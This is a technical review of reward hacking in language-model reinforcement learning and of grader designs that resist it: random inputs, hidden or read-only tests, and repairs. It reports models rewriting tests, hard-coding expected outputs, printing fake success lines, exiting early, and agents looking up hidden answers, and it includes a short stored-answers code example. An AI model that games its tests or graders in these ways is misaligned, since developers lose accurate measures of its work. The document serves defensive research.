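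One of Li, Wu and Liu's runs with the hardened judge shows that a policy can also remain in a state that earns no reward. In this run, on GSM8K, outputs averaged less than one word over the last 30 steps. The policy produced 480 outputs in those steps, but the judge accepted only 68 wrong outputs in the entire run. If none of the 480 was correct, at least 412 of them, or about 86 percent, went unrewarded. The policy had not learned the empty output as a reliable exploit, and the cause of the collapse is unclear, but the arithmetic of uniform groups predicts that it would persist.

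A KL penalty still acts in these groups, but only weakly at the small weights that developers often use. Suppose a model has two actions, the penalty weight is 0.001, and an exploit has risen from 0.1 to 99.9 percent of outputs. The penalty's gradient against the exploit is then about 14,000 times smaller than the reward's gradient in its favour was when the exploit made up half of all outputs. Adam scales up small gradients, so the actual steps may differ far less in size.

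Proximal Policy Optimization should respond faster at first. Its value network has learned to predict a reward of 1, so when every rollout receives 0, each gets an advantage of about −1 and becomes less likely. This continues until the value network learns to predict 0. The effect disappears if the implementation subtracts the batch average from the advantages, as GRPO does within each group.

The two algorithms also differ in how the earlier reward schedule affects unlearning. In Proximal Policy Optimization, if the exploit was previously rewarded only half the time, the value network predicts a reward of about 0.5, and the initial push against the exploit is half as strong as it would be after constant reward. Under GRPO, the next update depends only on the current policy and the new rewards, apart from the optimiser's running averages. Consistent past reward can therefore make an exploit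 harder to remove under GRPO only if it changed the policy so that honest attempts are rarer or less successful. One test of this prediction would be to compare policies that learned the same exploit under constant and intermittent reward, matched for their share of exploits and their honest skill.

### Repairs that leave some variants working

An incomplete repair can avoid uniform rewards within a group, but it can also reinforce the wrong outputs. Suppose an exploit makes up 99.9 percent of rollouts and the repaired grader still accepts 5 percent of the exploit's wordings. A group of eight then has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one rewarded exploit, but only a 0.16 percent chance of containing an honest success. Most of the updates would strengthen the wordings that still earn reward. If the grader instead accepted exploits at random 5 percent of the time, regardless of wording,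 the updates would favour no particular wording and would mostly cancel out.

Repairs can also lower the honest pass rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programming tasks in which 61.9 percent of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Tests like these would deny reward to correct, honest solutions just when the policy needs that reward to recover.

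The effect of a repair also depends on how it treats outputs that use the exploit. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the policies could rewrite their own tests. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter Phi model did so in 99.9 percent of its answers to new problems, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 78.9 percent. When the researchers removed write access and ran the real tests, Phi solved 1.2 percent of the problems and Llama solved 1.9 percent, compared with 15.2 and 6.8 percent for models trained without write access.

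A repaired grader that ignores the rewritten tests and runs the real ones would grade whatever solution each output still contains. At these pass rates, a step of 256 rollouts would include about three rewarded outputs from Phi and five from Llama, which is enough for some learning. But nothing would penalise rewriting the tests, so the policy could keep doing it, just as the keywords persisted harmlessly in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, and rewriting would earn reward again if the flaw returned.

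A stricter repair would fail every output that touches the tests. If the remaining outputs passed at each model's average rate, Llama would still produce about one rewarded output per step, but Phi would produce about one every 325 steps, and the original run lasted only 200. For a policy like Phi, a developer might therefore do better to ignore the exploit at first and penalise it only once honest attempts have recovered.

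### An exploit that failed and came back

Early in Wu and Tang's runs, both models largely gave up their first, unsuccessful way of rewriting the tests within about ten steps. This shows that a policy can abandon a common exploit that earns no reward. It also fits the arithmetic of mixed groups. The models used the exploit often but not always, so the groups could still include honest successes.

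The models went back to hacking once they found a version of the exploit that reliably passed. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between helped the policy devise this better exploit by teaching it what a passing output looks like. Their experiment does not establish this, and the low pass rate of honest attempts is a simpler explanation for the return to hacking. Under either explanation, a drop in hacking after a correction is weak evidence that the policy will not try a related exploit later.

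No one had corrected the grader in these runs. The first version of the exploit failed because of the models' own mistakes and had never reliably earned reward, so their early retreat from it is weak evidence of how they would respond if an exploit that had earned reward for hundreds of steps stopped working.

### Restarting from an earlier model

If an exploit has displaced all other behaviour, developers can repair the grader and start again from a model that never learned it. Wolf and colleagues ran the closest test of whether this works better than continuing to train the current model. Over four rounds of retraining, they compared starting each round from the original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, or a blend of the two. Restarting from the original model was robust, while policies trained from the other two starting points often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early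 round, even though later reward models were better.

This is evidence that a policy's learned behaviour can persist after the grader that rewarded it is replaced. The runs used Proximal Policy Optimization, so groups with uniform rewards can't explain this. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a policy carried over from earlier rounds may have lost so much variety in its outputs that later training has little effect. However, the experiment measured a general gap between learned and true scores and did not follow an individual exploit before and after it stopped earning reward. Restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned about the task.

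A fresh start helps only if the exploit does not return through the training data. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on another model's successful outputs, and a flawed grader counts exploits among the successes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the puzzle environment that *Right in the Right Way* later used. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had cheated without being told to, for instance by rewriting the test to return true.

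When eight models went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini solutions before trying reinforcement learning again. All six still almost never cheated at the start, but two Qwen models began using the exploit within 100 steps and, at their peaks, used it in 80 to 90 percent of rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. So a very low exploit rate at the start is poor evidence that a model will stay free of the exploit if the grader still rewards it.

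The demonstrations also influenced which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by overriding the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without demonstrations, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

The trained models also cheated on tasks where those methods were not available. Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, mostly by hard-coding expected results, rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after reinforcement learning. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the result suggests that closing one loophole may not remove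 a more general tendency to look for others.

Reducing the reward for cheating limited it when the reduction applied from the start of reinforcement learning. The researchers used a detector to catch any change to the protected files, and cut the reward for a successful exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In each case the exploit rate fell below 20 percent and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Exploits then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, the highest rate in the comparison. At that rate, honest attempts would also average slightly more reward than an exploit worth 0.75. The filter required an exact check of every solution, but only once, before training began.

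## Changing the tests and hiding the grader

A repair helps only after someone has noticed the exploit, but developers can also make grading unpredictable from the start. They can randomise the verdict, so that the same output sometimes passes and sometimes fails, or randomise the test, so that each grading uses new inputs. They can also leave the grader unchanged and conceal how it works. These measures have very different effects on how often an exploit earns reward.

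### New inputs for each grading

Take again the task of writing a Python function that adds up a list, with a grader that tries the function on [1, 2, 3] and on an empty list. The following submission stores the expected results:

```python
def total(xs):
    return {(1, 2, 3): 6, (): 0}.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

The submission passes both tests without adding anything. Suppose the grader instead draws random lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 99 and computes each total with a reference solution. Of the million possible lists, the submission gives the right total for only two, [1, 2, 3] and [0, 0, 0]. With a single test, its chance of being rewarded falls from 1 to two in a million, while a correct program still passes every time.

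The early exit ends the process before the first test runs, so it is still rewarded every time, whatever inputs the grader draws. Ray describes a related weakness in graders that accept printed output as evidence of correctness. If a grader looks for a line such as "all tests passed", a program can print that line regardless of the inputs. Closing these gaps requires changing the harness, such as by adding a separate process that calls the function, compares every result itself and counts a missing result as a failure.

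The table shows how often the grader rewards each of four kinds of output. The second column shows the rates when the grader flips a fifth of its verdicts at random.

| Output | Fixed tests | Fixed tests, random flips | New random inputs | Fixed tests, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored answers | 1 | 0.8 | Near 0 | 1 if the stored answers match |
| Early exit | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
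| Ordinary failure | 0 | 0.2 | Near 0 | 0 |

Randomly flipping verdicts affects the correct program and both exploits in the same way. Testing on new inputs distinguishes the correct program from the one that returns stored answers, because the verdict now depends on what the program computes. Hiding the tests changes only how easily the policy can produce the exploit, and each program's reward rate stays the same.

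New inputs also affect the reward for programs that are nearly right. Suppose a program fails on 1 percent of inputs. Ten fixed tests have a 90 percent chance of missing the error, and if they miss it, the program earns reward on that problem every time. With ten new tests for each grading, the program still passes 90 percent of the time, but it can fail on any problem. A correct program therefore passes about 10 percentage points more often on every problem, so training can gradually favour it.

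### Logic puzzles with renamed trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of this kind in training. Its puzzles describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original verifier checked only whether the answer gave every train the right label, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the labels.

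The improved verifier tested the same answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed but their colours and other features unchanged. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, while a list of the old names fails.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. In the run with the original verifier, they tracked what the improved verifier would have awarded. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original verifier's score kept rising while the improved verifier's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the improved verifier, which rewarded answers for passing on the renamed puzzle, the gap stayed near zero.

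This is direct evidence that a better test can remove the incentive for an exploit, although it comes from one run per verifier and one type of puzzle. A correct rule passes under any names, so the improvement did not come from noisy verdicts. Drawing new names at random each time would matter only if the names otherwise followed a pattern, because a policy might then learn to list the trains under both sets of names.

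Renaming also misses some exploits. A rule could describe each eastbound train by the colour and length of all its cars, which amounts to listing the trains without naming them. This rule would still pass after the trains are renamed, because their features stay the same. Catching it would require testing on new trains or limiting the rule's length.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models and counted the answers that passed the original verifier but failed on the renamed copy. Most of these shortcut answers came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles.

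| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved | Shortcuts among the hardest 250 | Shortcuts among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 74 percent of the hardest puzzles and solved 3 percent of them. If a developer trained it further on those puzzles with the original verifier, nearly all the reward would go to shortcuts. But a low solve rate does not by itself produce shortcuts. At low effort, GPT-5 mini solved few of the hardest puzzles and never used a shortcut. It used them only when it reasoned for longer.

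Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models that, as far as they could tell, had not gone through reinforcement learning with verifiers. They had to guess how the closed models were trained, so the comparison between Olmo-3 and Olmo-3.1 is more informative. Olmo-3.1 had the same set-up as Olmo-3 but more reinforcement learning, and it used 13 shortcuts while Olmo-3 used none.

### Repeated actions in Atari games

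Researchers met a similar problem in the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for training agents on Atari 2600 games. In its original form, almost every game began in the same state each time, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploited this by recording the sequences it had tried, replaying the best one and occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

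The paper proposed sticky actions to discourage memorisation. At each step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
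| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in these games, while DQN lost at most 11 percent. Sticky actions worked because they disrupted a memorised sequence far more than an agent that reacted to the screen. The scoring stayed exact. Flipping a fifth of a grader's verdicts does not affect exploits more than legitimate solutions in this way, and a two-line early exit has no long sequence to disrupt.

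Randomising only the start of the game was less effective. Some researchers had agents begin with a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a human player's game. Methods like the Brute still did well, because everything after the start remained deterministic. Something similar would happen if a programming task showed its randomly chosen test inputs in the prompt, since the policy could store answers for those inputs. The grader has to draw its inputs after the policy submits its program, or at least keep them hidden until then.

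*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default. In its comparison of two methods, sticky actions usually lowered scores but preserved the ranking. *First return, then explore* (2020) reported that random idle starts were still common and evaluated its own agent with both idle starts and sticky actions.

### Robots that relied on noise

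Work on robots shows how a learner can come to depend on randomness. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks in simulation to steer a two-wheeled robot, then transferred them to the real machine. They ran each task with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount, with five runs in each condition. They then scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

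| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One network developed in a noiseless simulator circled the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where the network was blind.

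A network from the simulator with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used a light sensor on each side of the robot, and when the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received too little light to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot advanced. This happened too rarely on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light.

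*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* concludes from this and other work that simulated noise should match real noise, and that too much is better than too little if an exact match is impossible. Jakobi and colleagues' averages give only mixed support for the preference for too much noise, because double noise did slightly better than none on one task and slightly worse on the other. The scores were also subjective, and each average covers only five networks.

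Random grading can create opportunities of the same kind, as when an agent resubmits its work until a noisy judge accepts it.

### Rewards as a source of information

A policy can learn an exploit without seeing the grader, because reward alone reinforces the exploit, as happened with Prime Intellect's hidden keywords.

Secrecy can still affect how often the policy produces an exploit. Suppose an exploit depends on details of the test file, and a policy that cannot read the file would produce it once in a million outputs. With 256 rollouts per step, the exploit would appear about once every 3,900 steps, so most runs would end before training could reinforce it. If reading the file raised the chance to one in a hundred, the exploit would appear two or three times per step on average.

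Hiding how the grader works only delays the spread of an exploit that the policy already produces by chance. In the earlier replicator example, the early exit took 8.6 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 50 percent of outputs. If a description of the grader raised the starting share to 5 percent, the early exit would reach 50 percent in 3.7 units. Hiding the description would delay reaching 50 percent by about 5 units, but the policy would end up using the exploit just as often.

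Partial credit makes a fixed suite of hidden tests much easier to memorise. Suppose the suite has five tests, and a policy trying to store the answers has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing each one. If the grader rewards only programs that pass all five, the policy guesses its way to a reward once in ten billion attempts. If the grader gives a fifth of the reward for each test, the policy earns something for each correct guess and can learn the answers one at a time. However, partial credit also helps honest learning on hard problems.

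### Visible, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared how finished models behaved with different levels of access to the tests. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3, and told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, so they counted passing as cheating.

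The researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 103 competition problems, and made two impossible versions of each. One version altered a single test, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs with one altered test and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the competition problems with one altered test.

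Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the software repairs to near zero. A model that can't see an altered test has little reason to write a program that returns the wrong value needed to pass. Most attempts that still passed seemed to come from models that wrote unusually general solutions to cope with unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

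Making the tests read-only restored the models' normal scores on solvable tasks and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited them in more than 79 percent of their successful cheating. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods that work even with read-only tests, including special cases for particular inputs and objects that compare as equal to anything.

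These results are consistent with the idea that hiding the tests blocks exploits that depend on knowing them. They do not show that hidden tests would stop reward hacking in training, because no model was being trained on the verdicts. Hiding tests during training might even reinforce the early exit more strongly. If honest attempts pass less often because the model cannot check its work against the tests, the gap q − s between the rate at which the exploit is rewarded and the honest pass rate grows.

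Other changes reduced cheating without hiding anything. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under looser instructions, but only 1 percent of the time when strictly instructed to stop and report faulty tests. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. On the software repairs, an option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Such instructions do not change what a flawed grader rewards, so training could weaken their effect.

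Giving models feedback on their submissions undermines efforts to hide the grader. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions and told the models which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original software repairs rose from 80 to 83 percent, and cheating on the repairs with contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 percent.

Agents with tools can also find hidden answers. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents reading later versions of the code in the project's history. It also cited a test by the company Scale AI in which blocking access to a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15 percent. Capable agents may also investigate the grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had tried to learn how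 a scorer worked.

### Random incentives and aversion to risk

The idea that uncertainty discourages gaming predates machine learning. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study a whole subject if they could not know which part the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this reasoning holds for an employer and a worker with two tasks. The employer wants effort on both tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier, and can pay only in proportion to measured results.

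A worker who knows how much each task pays can concentrate on the one that gives the most pay for the least effort. In the random scheme, the employer commits to a coin toss that decides which task carries the higher rate of pay. In a simplified example, the coin decides which task counts at all, and a worker has ten hours to spend, earning 1.2 points an hour on the easier task and 1 point an hour on the other. Ten hours on the easier task yield either 12 points or none, an average of 6. Splitting the time so that both tasks yield the same amount guarantees 5.45 points. A worker who dislikes risk may therefore work on both tasks, even though the average is lower.

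Ederer and colleagues prove that the random scheme can beat every transparent one, for example when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate. They also prove that some transparent scheme beats any random one when the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, when the worker's aversion to risk is too weak, or when the employer has little need for balanced effort. Under a random scheme, the employer must pay the worker extra for bearing the risk.

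A policy trained by gradient updates does not meet the second of these conditions. A plain policy-gradient update follows average reward, so it favours the gamble, which averages 6 points, over the certain 5.45. With GRPO, if a whole group shares one coin toss, the samples that gamble win half the time and lose half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the wins, so their average advantage is zero. The policy then has no preference between gambling and balanced work, but the theory requires it to prefer certainty.

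Most graders of programs give pass-or-fail rewards, which remove the effect even for a learner that dislikes risk. Ederer and colleagues note that in an earlier model, where effort changed only the probability of success, randomising which task paid more would have given the worker no reason to balance effort.

The theory suggests an alternative that needs no randomness. Ederer and colleagues considered only pay that rises linearly with results, partly because people find complicated contracts hard to understand. They note that a more complex transparent contract could give the worker the same incentives as any random one at a lower cost. A grader can use a complex formula without confusing anyone. If it rewards the lower of the two scores, ten hours on one task earn nothing and balanced work earns 5.45, so a policy that follows average reward learns to do both tasks.

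### Information that leaks over rounds

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reaches a more favourable result without assuming risk aversion. In its game, an evaluator scores models on a set of tasks, and a company chooses which model to build. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. Whatever fixed set the evaluator publishes, the company can build the model that does best on it, and there can be a wider range of tasks on which that model is not the best.

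If the evaluator instead keeps its tasks private and scores the model on one chosen at random, the company has to rely on its beliefs about what might come up. The loss to society is then at most

4B × (distance between the company's beliefs and the tasks' true importance)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The distance is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is informative only if the distance is below a quarter. The company may even prepare for tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, because it believes the evaluator might use them.

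A policy has no such beliefs, so the update simply reinforces whatever earned reward on the tests the grader drew. A language model may have learned from its original training data what tests usually look like, and this can influence its first outputs. But if the grader never draws a certain kind of test, the reward doesn't encourage the policy to prepare for it. For example, if a generator of random lists never produces an empty one, a function that crashes only on empty lists will pass every time, however many lists the grader draws.

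Truong and colleagues also model repeated evaluation, in which each round reveals k tasks to the company. Scoring on more tasks makes the score more accurate, since its variance falls roughly as 1/k, but it also reveals more. If the company starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and updates them on what it sees, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the total number of tasks. This bound becomes uninformative once the company has seen more than N/3 tasks. With 400 tasks and four per round, that takes about 33 rounds. With one per round, it takes 133.

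A training run reveals information about the hidden tests much faster than a public leaderboard does. With 256 rollouts per step, 500 steps produce 128,000 verdicts. If the tests are fixed, all of those verdicts are about the same tests. If the grader draws new inputs each time, the policy gains little from learning any one of them, but it can still adapt to patterns in the generator's inputs, such as the missing empty lists.

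The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to keep correcting its choice of tasks, using outside evidence such as user complaints and coverage audits. In simulations based on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the loss grew steadily without these corrections but peaked and then declined with them. The equivalent for a programming grader would be to add empty lists to the generator after an audit found programs that crash on them.

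### Variance, debugging and reproducibility

Random tests add some noise to training, because a wrong program can pass by luck. A program that handles 90 percent of inputs correctly passes five random tests 59 percent of the time and twenty tests 12 percent of the time. Using more tests makes lucky passes rarer but takes longer. If each rollout gets its own tests, two identical programs in a group can also receive different rewards. Drawing one set of tests for the whole group prevents this, and the tests still change the next time the problem comes up.

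The grader also needs a correct answer for every new input. This is trivial for sums, but a reference solution for a complex task may contain errors, and a generator may produce inputs the task doesn't allow. Either fault can make the grader reject correct programs and lower the honest pass rate. A fixed suite is easier to check by hand for such faults.

Grading with random tests can still be reproducible. A computer draws the tests from a starting number, called a seed. If the developer records the seed or the tests, anyone can repeat a disputed grading exactly, but the policy still cannot predict the tests. The seed should change each time, because a seed calculated from the prompt alone would give each problem the same tests throughout training. Sampled judges are harder to replay because small differences in hardware can change their text, so a developer may need to store each verdict.

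Random verdicts make debugging harder in another way. When a grader that flips a fifth of its verdicts fails a correct program, the cause could be a deliberate flip or a fault in the harness, and the developer can tell which only by logging the original verdict as well. Failures are easier to debug with random tests, because each one comes with an input on which the program and the reference solution disagree.

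Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can make outside auditing harder and reduce public accountability. A developer can limit this problem by hiding the tests from the policy but showing them to auditors, who may find an early-exit exploit before the policy learns it. Ray recommends attacking the verifier before training begins.
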